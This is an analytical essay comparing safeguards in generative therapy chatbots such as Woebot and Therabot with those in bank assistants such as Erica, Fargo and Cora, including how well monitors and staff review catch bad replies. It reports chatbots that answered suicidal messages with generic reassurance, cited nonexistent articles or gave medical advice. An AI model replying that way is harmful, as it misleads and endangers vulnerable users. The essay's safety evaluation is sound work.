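Even in this lower-risk group, the concerning-language classifier flagged at least one message from about a quarter of the people using the generative version. (The published breakdown of those users doesn't add up, probably because of a misprint, but 61 of the 81 had no flagged messages.) The app was designed to keep flagged messages from the language model, which seems a good choice. The model never received them, so the trial provides no evidence about how it would have answered. This design makes the classifier's miss rate perhaps the app's most important safety figure, but Campellone and colleagues don't report it or say how many of the flags were false alarms.

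The reviewers counted only failures that the company had defined in advance. The reply about the hangover passed because it gave no advice or diagnosis and was not offensive or off topic. It would still be a poor reply to someone worried about their drinking, and a clinician reviewing a script would probably have cut it. None of the four criteria covered whether a reply was good therapy. A reply agreeing with a user that her boss would never trust her again could have passed, even though it would reinforce the kind of thought that CBT tries to challenge.

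Campellone and colleagues count the Spanish replies as passes in their results but call them a "guardrail break" when discussing the trial's limitations. The replies seem harmless, but the trial required participants to read and write English, and the paper doesn't say whether the concerning-language classifier would recognise a suicidal message in Spanish. A script written only in English would at least have stayed in a language its reviewers had checked.

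Independent reviewers might have judged some replies differently, because deciding whether a sympathetic sentence amounts to advice takes judgement. All 15 authors worked for Woebot Health when it ran and funded the trial. The company keeps the data confidential, though outsiders can ask for access. The registry entry lists only user satisfaction as an outcome, in the whole group and among people with at least mild symptoms, and doesn't mention guardrail performance. None of this suggests that the reviewers misreported anything, but Woebot Health could easily have given a sample of replies to outside clinicians.

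Campellone and colleagues also don't report how many messages or draft replies each layer stopped, so it's unclear whether the model followed its instructions almost perfectly or the later checks caught many bad drafts. They suggest testing the system with individual guardrails removed. This would help a developer decide which layers to keep, since several filters add little protection if they all miss the same messages.

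The models used in the Woebot trial have long been retired. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 wrote most of the generated text, and a smaller model, text-curie-001, handled the gratitude journal. Anyone building the app today would have to use a different model, so the trial is not direct evidence about a current product. It is better evidence for the design, in which a script controls the conversation, a crisis check runs before the model, and the model writes only short replies at chosen points. A newer model would probably respond better to a one-word message about a hangover, but someone would still have to review its replies.

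### What the model added

The generative version's clearest improvement was in understanding users' problems. It misread 2% of them, compared with 31% for the scripted version. Users decided whether Woebot had understood, and reviewers only counted their answers, so this figure depends less on staff judgement than the guardrail result does.

Some of the gap may come from how the two versions phrased their guesses. In the paper's example, a user says the day was stressful and they are depressed. The model replies that the stress of the day seems to have left them feeling down, and the user more or less agrees. A paraphrase that close to the user's words is hard to reject, whereas the scripted version had to choose a category, which could be plainly wrong. Still, being asked about sleep after describing an argument with a sister is annoying, so much of the improvement was probably real.

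Yet the people who felt better understood were no more satisfied than the other group, and their bond with Woebot was about as strong. Their bond score was also close to the average of 3.84 that Darcy, Daniels and colleagues had found among users of the public app. Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, offered several explanations in a Woebot Health post. The model's role may have been too limited to make a difference. Woebot may also seem empathic when it checks its guess with people, even if the guess is wrong. The CBT exercises depend mainly on the user's own effort, which a cleverer reply may not change. She added that self-reported symptoms fell in both groups, with no difference between them. The trial was too small to detect a modest difference, and it had no untreated group, so it can't show that either version caused the improvement.

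The model's role was limited. Participants in the generative group had about 21,600 exchanges with Woebot, and the model generated 2,207 replies. If each exchange contained one reply from Woebot, about nine in ten replies were still scripted. This helps explain why so few people could tell the versions apart. It also means that the clean safety record comes from a mostly scripted app, and is little evidence of how safe an app would be if a model wrote everything.

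People using the generative version had 22% fewer exchanges. Campellone and colleagues suggest that it may have been more efficient, which is plausible, since a wrong guess about a problem takes extra messages to correct. Or people may have found it less engaging. They had fewer sessions but were active on slightly more days, so their usage doesn't show which explanation is right. The trial was not designed to test such differences statistically.

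It is unclear how much of the benefit required generated text, because the trial had no group in which a language model only interpreted messages and chose from prewritten replies. That design might have achieved most of the gain in accuracy while preserving closed output. In a later company trial with 203 participants, described in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *potency and precision investigation*, Woebot went back to selecting its responses from a list. Selecting replies seems the better choice for an app like Woebot unless generated ones can be shown to improve people's symptoms or keep them using it.

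### Why the app closed

In April 2025 Woebot Health emailed users that it would retire the app on 30 June. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) reported that users could download their conversations until then and that the company would anonymize all account data after 31 July. The trial paper came out on 23 May, between the announcement and the closure.

In 2021, the company raised $90 million in a single funding round, and the FDA gave its postpartum product a breakthrough designation. The designation offers a company closer contact with the agency and faster review, but does not authorize it to sell the product. By 2024, the company was working with health systems in Ohio and New Jersey.

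*What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025) reports that Darcy attributed the closure to the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorization. Those requirements were already a problem before the company tried to add generative features. The new features created another problem because the FDA had not explained how developers should test products based on language models. In STAT's *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (2025), Darcy said that AI was moving faster than the agency could regulate it.

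The first of these reasons concerns the scripted product. Clinicians had approved every line, and the company had run more than a dozen randomized trials, but authorization was still too expensive or too difficult to obtain. The assurances a script allows may have made Woebot safer without making it much easier to market as a treatment.

Uncertainty over generative products continued well after Woebot closed. In September 2025, when the FDA announced a November meeting of advisers on generative mental health devices, Aguilar (2025) reported that the agency had yet to offer clear guidance on how developers might seek approval. The FDA released its discussion paper on testing generative devices 14 months after the closure.

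Darcy's explanation is probably incomplete. The public app had operated for years without FDA authorization, and these accounts contain no sign that the agency ordered it to close. Authorization would have mattered mainly if the company wanted to sell Woebot as a treatment for a specific illness. By 2025 people could also discuss their problems with general-purpose chatbots that replied far more flexibly than a script, which must have made a scripted app harder to sell.

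The company itself survived. In July 2025 Aguilar reported that nine people were working on something new and that this time they would avoid the FDA. They do not appear to have released a product since.

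## Therabot and later therapy apps that generate freely

In the generative version of Woebot, a script still ran the conversation and supplied about nine in ten replies. Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, has no script, and a language model writes all its replies, even to people in crisis. For safety, its developers rely on expert-curated training examples, a classifier that looks for signs of crisis, and staff who read the conversations. In a randomized trial published in 2025, Therabot's users improved more than people on a waiting list. Staff had to step in 28 times, so the trial is much weaker evidence for an unsupervised chatbot than for a supervised one.

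### What replaces the script

Nicholas Jacobson, the clinical psychologist who leads the Therabot project, thinks scripted apps fail because everybody gets the same content, as he explained in Hepburn's *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now*. His team began work on Therabot in 2019. They fine-tuned two openly available models, Falcon-7B and LLaMA 2-70B, by training them further on selected examples. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the examples were therapy dialogues curated by a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist.

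Jacobson told Hepburn that a prompt might have only a superficial effect, whereas fine-tuning changes a model's core working knowledge. This seems partly right, since what the user types can weaken a prompt's effect. But Therabot's users see new sentences that resemble the dialogues experts approved, never the dialogues themselves. Its training data was reviewed, but its output is not limited to approved sentences and can't be traced back to them.

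When a user sends Therabot a message, the software combines it with a standing prompt and the conversation so far, and the model writes a reply. A separate classifier screens for language that suggests a crisis. If it finds any, Therabot keeps replying but shows a flashing button that can connect the user directly to 911, the 988 suicide line or a text helpline, and a staff member calls or texts the user.

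Woebot's developers made the opposite choice and kept flagged messages away from the model. Jacobson would rather people stayed with something they are already willing to use, because cutting them off could itself do harm. That argument is reasonable in the case of users who ignore the button and won't pick up the phone. Letting the conversation continue also makes false alarms less disruptive, since a user who mentions death with no thought of acting on it can keep talking. But this also means the model handles the most dangerous conversations by design.

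During the trial, staff read every reply after Therabot had sent it and contacted the user to correct any they found inappropriate. This protects people less than closed output does, because reviewers can only limit the harm from a bad reply, and only if they read it soon enough.

### The trial

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of Therabot with 210 adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had major depression or generalized anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder, and many had more than one of these problems. The researchers randomly assigned 106 people to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted users to talk to it every day for four weeks, and they kept access for another four weeks without prompts.

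*GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* gives the main results. It is a critique from the National Elf Service, a British website that reviews mental health research. The depression scores come from a standard questionnaire scored out of 27. The other two rows show how much more the Therabot group improved than the waiting-list group, in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals.

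| Outcome | After four weeks | After eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in depression score, Therabot | 6.1 points | 7.9 points |
| Fall in depression score, waiting list | 2.6 points | 4.2 points |
| Extra improvement in anxiety | 0.84 (0.38 to 1.30) | 0.79 (0.32 to 1.26) |
| Extra improvement in weight concerns | 0.82 (0.26 to 1.37) | 0.63 (0.07 to 1.18) |

The headline figure was an average 51% reduction in depressive symptoms among people who used Therabot. People on the waiting list also improved, and after eight weeks their scores had fallen about half as far. The difference between the groups is a better estimate of Therabot's effect. It was about 3.5 points after four weeks and 3.7 after eight, which would still be a worthwhile benefit from an app.

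Therabot's estimated effect on weight concerns is much larger than that of the scripted chatbot Tessa, which improved them by only 0.20 standard deviations at three months. But Tessa's trial had 700 participants, while only 89 people in the Therabot trial were at high risk of an eating disorder, and Therabot's confidence interval at eight weeks includes Tessa's figure. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) wrongly described this high-risk group as diagnosed with an eating disorder. As *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* points out, they were at elevated risk but did not have an established disorder, so the finding is about prevention.

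Participants knew whether they had Therabot, and they rated their own symptoms. Some of the improvement could therefore come from hope, or from doing something every day about feeling bad. A comparison with another chatbot would help separate these effects. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot of this kind, which assigned 185 adults to a generative therapy chatbot, to ChatGPT or to assessments only. With about 60 people per group, though, the pilot could reliably detect only fairly large differences.

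The Woebot trial had the opposite weakness, with a scripted comparison group but no untreated one. Neither trial can show whether a freely generating chatbot treats depression better than a good scripted one.

The participants were also a selected group. They had answered an advertisement, about 60% had at least a bachelor's degree, and around 27% were already receiving other treatment. Heinz and colleagues excluded people with suicidal ideation, severe depression, mania or psychosis.

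### What the staff did

Even after that screening, staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, including expressions of suicidal ideation. They also corrected 13 inappropriate replies, some of which gave medical advice.

Users sent an average of 260 messages each, or about 27,000 in total. If Therabot replied once to each message, the 13 corrections by staff amount to roughly one reply in 2,100. But if each correction went to a different user, 12% of the Therabot group received a reply bad enough that staff contacted them about it.

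Woebot's model had no recorded failures, but it generated far fewer replies, so the published figures don't show that it was safer per reply. If failures were independent, a system that failed once in 2,100 replies would still have about a one-in-three chance of producing 2,207 replies, the number Woebot generated, without a failure. This comparison is rough because the two teams defined a bad reply differently.

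The staff reviewers were part of the system that Heinz and colleagues tested. If a company sold the same model without them, the trial evidence would no longer match the product, even with the model's weights unchanged. Staff made at most 28 interventions among 106 people, which can hardly explain the average improvement in symptoms, so the evidence that Therabot helps people might carry over fairly well to an unreviewed version. The safety evidence would not carry over, because nobody knows what would have happened if staff had not called some people and corrected bad medical advice given to others.

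A single total can also hide differences between illnesses. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, Jacobson argues that each condition needs its own safety measures, citing the reinforcement of harmful weight loss as an example. Tessa's failure supports his argument. Thirteen corrections across three conditions are too few to show whether people at risk of an eating disorder received a disproportionate number of them.

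### Can anyone afford to read everything?

Olisaeloka and colleagues think manual review of every interaction is unlikely to scale, and they are probably right about cheap consumer apps. At the speed of Tessa's reviewers, reading an average Therabot user's 260 messages and the replies to them would take about a quarter of an hour, or some 23,000 hours for 100,000 users. Generated replies may well take longer to read than Tessa's short lines. At the trial's rates, staff would also need to make about 12,000 corrections and 14,000 safety interventions for those 100,000 users.

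This looks more manageable for a clinic, because fifteen minutes of reading takes less time than one therapy session and covers weeks of conversation. It is harder to have enough trained people available when users are in trouble.

Alison Darcy, Woebot's founder, warns about the cost of oversight in the same Academy publication. Her company had a safety committee chaired by an outside physician, a doctoral-level head of safety monitoring, and supporting staff. She now thinks such arrangements can be so slow and expensive that they encourage companies to behave as if nobody regulated them. Her company paid for much of this to oversee a script, and a generative app would need all of it plus the reviewers.

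Software might do some of the work of reading conversations. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues, 2026) describes ASTRA, a monitor that uses a language model to check a whole conversation for eight kinds of risk behaviour. Three clinicians wrote 100 artificial conversations to test it, and human raters' judgments served as the correct answers.

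ASTRA caught all 21 conversations in which a user indicated thoughts of self-harm, including the subtle ones, and raised no false alarms in that category. It did worse at detecting problems in the chatbot's replies. It missed about a quarter of the cases in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to respond properly to it, and about a third of the conversations in which the chatbot made rude, repetitive or otherwise inappropriate remarks.

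So the monitor was best at spotting users in distress, which Therabot's crisis classifier is already meant to do. It was weak at recognising bad replies, which staff did on the other 13 occasions. ASTRA has no separate category for medical advice. It also samples its answers at a temperature of 1, so the same transcript could be rated differently on a second run.

Twenty-one cases is a small sample, and conversations invented by clinicians may be tidier than real ones. A better test would run a monitor silently during a trial in which staff read every conversation, then count the problems that only the staff found. If the monitor missed very few, a company would have grounds for having people review only the flagged conversations.

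### Safeguards in other apps

Few developers of generative therapy chatbots have gone as far as Therabot's. Olisaeloka and colleagues searched for published studies up to July 2025 and found 21 systems from 11 countries. Developers had fine-tuned 12 of them, and nine relied at least partly on instructions in a prompt. Four looked up material in a reviewed library before replying, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. A smaller group combined a model with risk classifiers or fixed rules. One Belgian system responded to high-risk topics with a rule-based reply containing details of crisis lines, instead of using ChatGPT.

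Five of the 21 studies were randomized trials. Several others described prototypes or tried them on invented users. Only the Woebot and Therabot trials reported a formal process for monitoring adverse events, and no study defined an adverse event for a generative chatbot. *A Scoping Review of Generative AI in Mental Health Support* reached a similar result with a different set of studies, of which 18% had safety protocols for detecting risk and 16% had them for harmful content.

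HopeBot, which used GPT-3.5 with a structured prompt to screen for depression, answered simulated suicidal messages with generic reassurance and did not direct the user to emergency care. ComPeer, a peer-support chatbot for students, cited articles that do not exist.

Olisaeloka and colleagues conclude that systems with several layers of protection consistently appeared to do better than simpler ones. I find this plausible, but their evidence is thin. The studies did not test the same messages on different designs, and most developers did little to look for harm. Therabot's 13 corrections are on record because staff read every reply. A chatbot with no reviewers and no reported failures could easily have done worse without anyone noticing.

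Limbic Care is a commercial app that uses GPT-4 to write its side of the conversation. Proprietary machine-learning modules around GPT-4 interpret what patients type, detect their emotional state and support decisions about safety. Patients in group CBT on Britain's National Health Service used the app between sessions for eight to ten weeks to work through exercises their clinicians had assigned. Clinicians monitored the conversations for harmful replies.

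In an evaluation before deployment, clinicians rated the system with those modules higher on therapeutic alliance and overall performance. These ratings measure the quality of the conversation, not how many dangerous messages the modules catch. The later study compared the app with a workbook but did not randomize patients, so the groups may have differed from the start. As with Therabot, clinicians were also involved, so any benefit can't be attributed to the app alone.

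### A layered design on paper

In 2025, Boit and Patil published MIND-SAFE, a detailed plan for combining such safeguards, in *A Prompt Engineering Framework for Large Language Model–Based Mental Health Chatbots*. If a user typed, "I'm useless and everyone at work knows it," a keyword search and a small classifier would first give the message a risk score. If the score exceeded a set threshold, the system would skip the language model and offer a crisis line or alert a human therapist.

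This message would probably pass. Another classifier would detect negative self-talk and choose a matching technique, such as helping the user question the thought. The software would then look up the user's profile, which holds mood trends and coping strategies that have helped before, but no transcripts. It might also fetch material from a library of verified techniques. It would put all of this into the prompt, along with rules that therapists had helped write.

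A final filter would check the draft reply for banned content, such as information about lethal means, and for a harsh or commanding tone. If the draft failed, the system could generate another or send a prewritten reply. Therapists would read anonymized logs periodically and adjust the prompts.

The prewritten reply is sensible because it gives the app a fixed response to use when generation fails. But as in Woebot's pipeline, a crisis message that the first check misses goes on to the model. The last filter might catch a harmful answer, but it would let a bland one through because it would contain nothing to ban.

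Boit and Patil call their work conceptual and have not tested it. They propose to compare the full design with a simpler chatbot that has the same crisis detection and final filter. That is the ethical way to run the study, because nobody should get a chatbot without basic protection. But the comparison couldn't show how well the detection and filter work, because both groups would have them. Developers would have to measure that separately, on simulated conversations or logs that people had already reviewed.

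### Keeping people engaged, and failing the few

The main argument for free generation is that people stop using scripted apps. Hepburn cites research in which only 4% of those who downloaded a mental health app were still using it after 15 days. Jacobson adds that scripts have to address problems one at a time, although someone who drinks to get through parties may have a drinking problem and social anxiety that make each other worse. *Generative AI in Youth Mental Health Apps* cites a study in which users found generative chatbots more engaging and flexible than rule-based ones.

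People in Therabot's trial kept using it. Ninety-five per cent tried it, and on average they used it on 24 days, for about six hours in total. They rated their working relationship with it at 3.59 out of 5, which Heinz and colleagues consider comparable to outpatient psychotherapy. But people in trials are unusually persistent, and the app prompted these users every day. People using Woebot, which was purely scripted, were also active on most days of their trial and rated their bond with it at 3.9, although that score covers only part of the relationship. The comparison gives little reason to credit generation with keeping Therabot's users. The 4% figure is for people who downloaded apps outside a trial, and a fair test would follow such people for both kinds of app.

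The argument against free generation is that a bad reply could be fatal if it goes to someone who is suicidal, so a rate of one in 2,100 that would be tolerable for people having a mildly bad day may be too high for them. Olisaeloka and colleagues point out that people may disclose suicidal thoughts more freely to a generative chatbot than to a person. If so, the quality that keeps people talking to the chatbot also leads to more conversations in which a mistake could be fatal. Therabot's trial, like Woebot's, excluded suicidal people and so left most of this risk unmeasured.

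Jacobson would reply that people who give up on a scripted app also come to harm, but unseen. Some get no care, and others turn to ChatGPT. In one US survey that Olisaeloka and colleagues cite, nearly half of the language-model users with mental health conditions had used the models for psychological support. Therabot with its reviewers looks better than a general chatbot with no clinical staff. Without the reviewers, its advantage is much less certain, and the FDA has not authorized any mental health chatbot whose level of supervision could serve as a standard.

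Therabot's developers have not proposed dropping the supervision. According to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), the app was in beta testing in July 2026, and several trials in clinical settings were finishing or about to start. Jacobson and Michael Heinz, a psychiatrist and the trial's first author, have founded a company to release Therabot with clinical monitoring of safety and outcomes. They still warn that generative chatbots without clinician oversight can become dangerous to people in crisis.

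## Bank assistants: fixed answers and language models

Therabot's developers dropped the script because they thought it drove users away. Bank of America has kept one for Erica, the assistant in its mobile app, which customers use about two million times a day. The bank's executives say that language models make too many mistakes to answer customers directly, but since July 2026 the staff who take customers' calls have received advice from a generative tool. Wells Fargo uses a language model to interpret customers' requests, and NatWest in Britain uses one to write answers. None of the three banks appears to have published how often its assistant gets a request wrong, so it is hard to tell which bank's level of caution is justified.

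### From a typed request to a payment

Erica launched in 2018 and can match requests to more than 700 intents, each attached to a curated answer or a workflow. American Banker's *How Bank of America's Erica does the work of 11,000 people* gives the example of a customer who types that they want to send Jorge $20 from their checking account for last week's lunch. Erica classifies this as most likely a payment through Zelle, a US network for sending money between bank accounts. The workflow finds Jorge in the customer's contacts and fills in his details, the amount and the memo "Lunch last week". It then shows the customer the completed form for confirmation.

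This last step is a good defence against misreading. If Erica picks the wrong Jorge, or turns $20 into $200, the customer can see the mistake before any money moves. This only works if customers read the screen, and many will tap through one they have seen often. The protection doesn't depend on how the form was filled in, so it would work about as well if a language model had interpreted the message.

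Requests for information get a weaker check. Roughly 40% of the time, customers start by typing a question, and Erica offers a list of common questions to choose from. If none of them fits, it suggests related topics or a conversation with an employee, who receives the transcript. Choosing from the list lets customers correct a misreading, much as Woebot's users could when it asked whether it had understood their problem. It doesn't help them notice that an approved answer is out of date. (The other 60% of the time, customers go to Erica's home page, which shows alerts about matters such as a rise in a subscription price.)

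Steven Ramirez, a banking consultant, told American Banker that a bank can validate a system like Erica, track whether its performance drifts, and count on almost complete repeatability. This seems fair, though Bank of America has updated Erica 75,000 times over seven years, or about 29 times a day. Any of those updates could cause a fault. For example, new training phrases for "replace my card" might capture messages that used to match "lock my card". Repeatability makes such faults easier to find, because the bank can rerun a large file of old requests after each update and check every one whose answer changed. Lawyers and compliance staff work on Erica's team, though the executives didn't describe how they test changes.

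Lazzaro (2026) reports in *Inside Bank of America's 'build once' AI strategy* that Erica's first version used BERT, an open-source language model that shares its basic architecture with today's chatbots. BERT turns text into numbers that a classifier can use, but it doesn't compose replies. Bank of America has therefore accepted language models for reading customers' messages but refused to use them to write the answers.

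The bank could change its mind fairly easily. Hari Gopalkrishnan, its chief technology and information officer, told Lazzaro that Erica is a platform and that the bank always expected to replace the models on it. The bank built a second generation of the platform in 2025. *Inside Erica* (2026), a business-school teaching case, asks students whether the bank could add generative AI to Erica without losing accuracy.

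### Is 2% too many?

Gopalkrishnan gave American Banker two reasons for keeping large language models out of Erica. One was cost, since customers type short messages and matching them to intents doesn't require an expensive model. The other was accuracy. He said that even if the best models avoid making things up 98% of the time, a bank cannot be wrong the other 2%.

If every one of Erica's interactions drew on such a model, the number of wrong answers per day would be

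2,000,000 × 0.02 = 40,000

If the model handled only the 40% that begin with a typed question, the figure would be 16,000. Either figure would be alarming for a company that tells people when their payments are due.

But Erica makes mistakes too, and the bank has published no error rate to compare with the 2%. The nearest figure is for Jeanie, Fifth Third's assistant. Fifth Third said in August 2026 that Jeanie could handle more than 150 banking needs and recognised customers' intents with about 90% accuracy, up from about 20% at its launch. If Erica were also 90% accurate, it would misread about 80,000 of 800,000 typed questions a day, five times the 16,000 wrong answers that a language model might give.

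This comparison is too harsh on Erica, because a misread request is often harmless. A customer who asks about a lost card and sees a list of questions about credit scores can try again. An invented answer about a wire-transfer fee, however, looks exactly like a correct one. Gopalkrishnan's argument is therefore better read as being about errors that customers can't detect. A library of reviewed answers probably does have a large advantage in avoiding those, but it can't prevent them all. A customer whose transfer is late might pick the question about wire transfers when they had used a slower kind of payment, and get an accurate answer that doesn't apply to their payment.

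The bank could settle much of this cheaply by taking a random sample of typed requests, asking trained staff what each customer wanted, and counting how many customers got a wrong answer without being offered a way to correct it. If the true rate were about 2%, a sample of 3,000 would estimate it to within about half a percentage point. Erica receives that many typed questions roughly every five minutes. Staff could then give the same requests to a language model supplied with the bank's policies and mark its answers in the same way. Call-centre employees would be worth including in the comparison, since they also make mistakes and are the realistic alternative for many customers.

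The 2% figure is unreliable because Gopalkrishnan didn't name a test, and published "hallucination rates" measure very different things. In tests published in October and November 2026, the independent firm Artificial Analysis took the questions each model failed to answer correctly and counted how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, both at maximum effort, and 11% and 4% for two versions of Google's Gemini 4.

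A 59% rate doesn't mean that 59% of answers are wrong. If a model answers a fraction a of all questions correctly and guesses on a fraction g of the rest, its share of wrong answers is

(1 − a) × g

Suppose g is 0.59. On obscure questions, of which the model gets half right, about 30% of its replies would be wrong. On routine questions about a bank's own products, it might get 99% right, and about 0.6% of its replies would be wrong. With g at 0.04, the share of wrong replies to routine questions would fall to 0.04%, or 320 of 800,000 typed questions. These figures are illustrations, because how often a model guesses could change when it is given the bank's documents. They suggest that a bank's choice of model and the material it supplies could matter more than any general figure for language models. Tests of whether customer-service models follow a company's rules would be more relevant than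 tests of general knowledge.

Gopalkrishnan's argument also applies only to models that write answers. A model that picks from Erica's 700 intents can't invent a fee, though it can choose the wrong intent.

### Giving the model to staff instead

In July 2026, Bank of America (2026) announced that it had added generative AI to EricaAssist, a tool that more than 18,000 customer service representatives use during calls. The tool summarises why the client is calling, gathers relevant information and recommends next steps. The bank said that guidance appears in under three seconds and that the tool shortens the average call by nearly a minute, but gave no figure for accuracy.

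The reasoning is that an employee reads the generated text, and the customer hears only what the employee decides to say. This is stronger protection than in the Therabot trial, where staff read replies after the chatbot had sent them. The employee can also check details with the caller. If the summary lists a declined card as the reason for the call, a client who wants to dispute a charge will correct it within seconds.

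If the model is wrong in a fraction e of calls and the employee misses a fraction m of those errors, the customer gets wrong guidance in e × m of calls. For example, if the model is wrong in 2% of calls, an employee who misses one error in ten reduces wrong guidance to 0.2% of calls, and one who misses half reduces it to 1%. Bank of America has not published the model's error rate or the share of errors its employees miss.

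For recommended next steps, m may well be fairly high. Experienced representatives will spot a suggestion that contradicts a policy they know well, but they need the tool least. New recruits who ask it about an unfamiliar procedure have little to check the answer against. Part of the saving of nearly a minute per call may come from less checking. If staff now read a summary of a procedure instead of looking it up, they no longer do the reading that would expose a bad summary. Customers may also find a wrong answer more convincing from a confident employee than from a chatbot.

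A human reader guarantees that the model can't answer a client by itself and that the bank can hold a particular person responsible for what the client was told. The answer may still be wrong. The bank could measure how often staff pass on wrong answers by adding known errors to practice calls and counting how many the staff repeat.

Merrill, the bank's wealth management business, has been testing a more cautious use of generated text. Its representatives use Ask Merrill, a version of Erica with about 10,000 prepared answers. Some procedures are long, such as the one for handling a dead client's account, which takes up six pages of slides. American Banker reported that a team was letting a model draft short answers to questions about such material, with a person reviewing and approving the content. If Merrill stores and reuses each approved answer, the output stays closed, because the reviewer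 has time to check the draft against the source and does so once for all users. EricaAssist composes its guidance during the call, so each representative has to judge new text while talking to a client.

### Where customers meet a language model

American Banker also reported, around the start of 2026, that US banks with assistants based on large language models did not yet offer them to customers, because of the risk of errors. This was too broad as worded, because Wells Fargo's assistant, Fargo, had used Google's language models since its launch in 2023. VentureBeat's *Wells Fargo's Google LLM-driven assistant may reach 100 million interactions per year* says that Fargo started with PaLM 2.

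But the model's job in Fargo is narrow. VentureBeat's *Wells Fargo's AI assistant just crossed 245 million interactions* describes how the system worked in 2025. If a customer speaks to the app, it transcribes the speech locally. The bank's systems, including a small language model that looks for personal information, then remove sensitive details. A request to send $20 to Jorge might reach Google with a placeholder instead of his name. Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 identifies the intent and the relevant details, such as which type of account the customer means. The bank's own software restores the missing information, does any calculations and carries out the request. Chintan Mehta, the bank's chief information officer, said that none of the internal connections used to carry out requests pass through the language model.

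Fargo is therefore a hybrid system with a deterministic core, and its language model does roughly the same job as Erica's classifier. The model's worst possible error should be misidentifying a request. It can't generate replies to customers, and anyone who typed instructions to manipulate it would still have to get past the bank's ordinary payment controls. The 2% argument is much weaker against this design.

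Some of the older assurances are still weaker in Fargo than in Erica. A rented generative model might assign an ambiguous message to different intents on different days, so repeatability is less certain. Wells Fargo also replaced PaLM 2 with Gemini, and changing models can change how the assistant classifies borderline messages. The bank could check for this by rerunning old requests, as it could with any classifier, but it hasn't published the results of such a test. Its public figures measure usage. Fargo handled 245.4 million interactions in 2024, and Wells Fargo (2026) announced in March that the total had passed one billion. A large total is poor evidence of accuracy, for the same reason that 5,289 users without a similar complaint were poor evidence about Tessa.

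Fargo is consistent with a narrower version of American Banker's claim, that US banks were not letting language models write the answers their customers read. Citi's analytics chief, Promiti Dutta, had said in 2024 that putting language models in front of customers was still too risky, according to VentureBeat.

NatWest has been less cautious. In November 2023 it announced Cora+, a generative version of its assistant, Cora, built with IBM. Cora+ was meant to answer conversationally, drawing on several of the bank's sources for information about products, services and careers. A model that writes answers from bank documents can combine two accurate passages into a misleading sentence, an error that Erica and Fargo should not be able to make. In March 2025, when NatWest announced a partnership with OpenAI, it credited Cora's generative features with a 150% improvement in customer satisfaction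 and said that staff had to step in less often. The first figure is hard to interpret without the starting score, because a rise from 10% satisfied to 25% and a rise from 36% to 90% are both improvements of 150%. Higher satisfaction also doesn't show that the answers were correct, since customers may not discover an error until they act on it.

Fifth Third's 2026 app is less like Cora than it sounds. In June, the bank announced an "AI-powered" interface in which customers type what they need, such as "replace card" or "closest branch", and the app takes them to the right screen, to Jeanie or to an employee. Crosman (2026), in *Fifth Third injects AI into its mobile app*, called it a navigational aid. PulseAugur's *Fifth Third Bank adds AI navigation to mobile app* repeats a description of the interface as neither generative nor agentic, meaning that it doesn't compose text or carry out tasks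 by itself. This description is second-hand, but it fits the bank's own account of the release as a first step towards letting customers ask the bank to take action.

Fifth Third has been more open than the others about how accurately its system interprets customers' questions. Jeanie started in May 2020 with 35 intents and 3,000 training phrases, which the bank later increased to 156 and 30,000. Much of the rise in accuracy presumably came from this kind of work. But a 90% accuracy figure doesn't distinguish a customer who had to rephrase a question from one who was sent to the wrong place without realizing it.

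| Assistant | What a generative model does | What the bank has reported |
|---|---|---|
| Erica | Nothing | Use and number of updates |
| EricaAssist | Advises an employee during a call | Speed and shorter calls |
| Fargo | Identifies the request | Number of interactions |
| Fifth Third's app, with Jeanie | Apparently nothing | About 90% of intents recognised; 42% of requests resolved without staff |
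| Cora | Writes some answers | Satisfaction and less need for staff |

### Customers who can't get past the chatbot

The argument about 2% doesn't account for customers who get no useful answer. In June 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a report that drew on complaints from bank customers. The report found that chatbots could help with simple questions but did worse with more complicated problems. Some customers got stuck in what the bureau called "doom loops" of repetitive, unhelpful replies, with no way to reach a person.

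A script can trap customers in a loop at least as easily as a language model can, even though a lawyer may have approved every sentence. The bureau also warned that a chatbot might fail to recognise when customers were exercising a legal right. Suppose a customer who wants to dispute a charge types "I never bought this". If the classifier files the message under "transaction details", the chatbot could reply with the correct date and amount, and the customer may lose protection by waiting too long to dispute the charge. For a bank, recognising a dispute is part of safe fallback, much as recognising a suicidal message is for a therapy app.

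Banks often judge their chatbots by containment, the share of enquiries that never reach staff. Fifth Third says Jeanie's containment rate rose from 3% to 42%. Bank of America reports about 43% for CashPro Chat, its version of Erica for corporate clients, and wants to raise that figure. Customers who get stuck in a doom loop and give up don't reach staff either, so their enquiries can count as successes unless the bank excludes them. A more informative measure would be how many "contained" customers called about the same problem within the next week.

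Bank of America seems to have taken the danger seriously. Erica offers a person when none of its suggestions fits, and customers who accept don't have to identify themselves again. Gopalkrishnan said the bank puts much of its effort into this handover. Leaving out language models still has a real drawback, since they cope better with unusual wording and might reduce the problem further.

### What model-risk guidance covers

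Other US supervisors oversee how banks test the models they rely on. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk. The guidance, known to bankers as SR 11-7 after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter, asked banks to validate their models and to have qualified people challenge them. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, wrote in response to a White House request for views on regulation that the guidance remained an effective foundation even for AI, although it wanted parts clarified (CBA, 2025).

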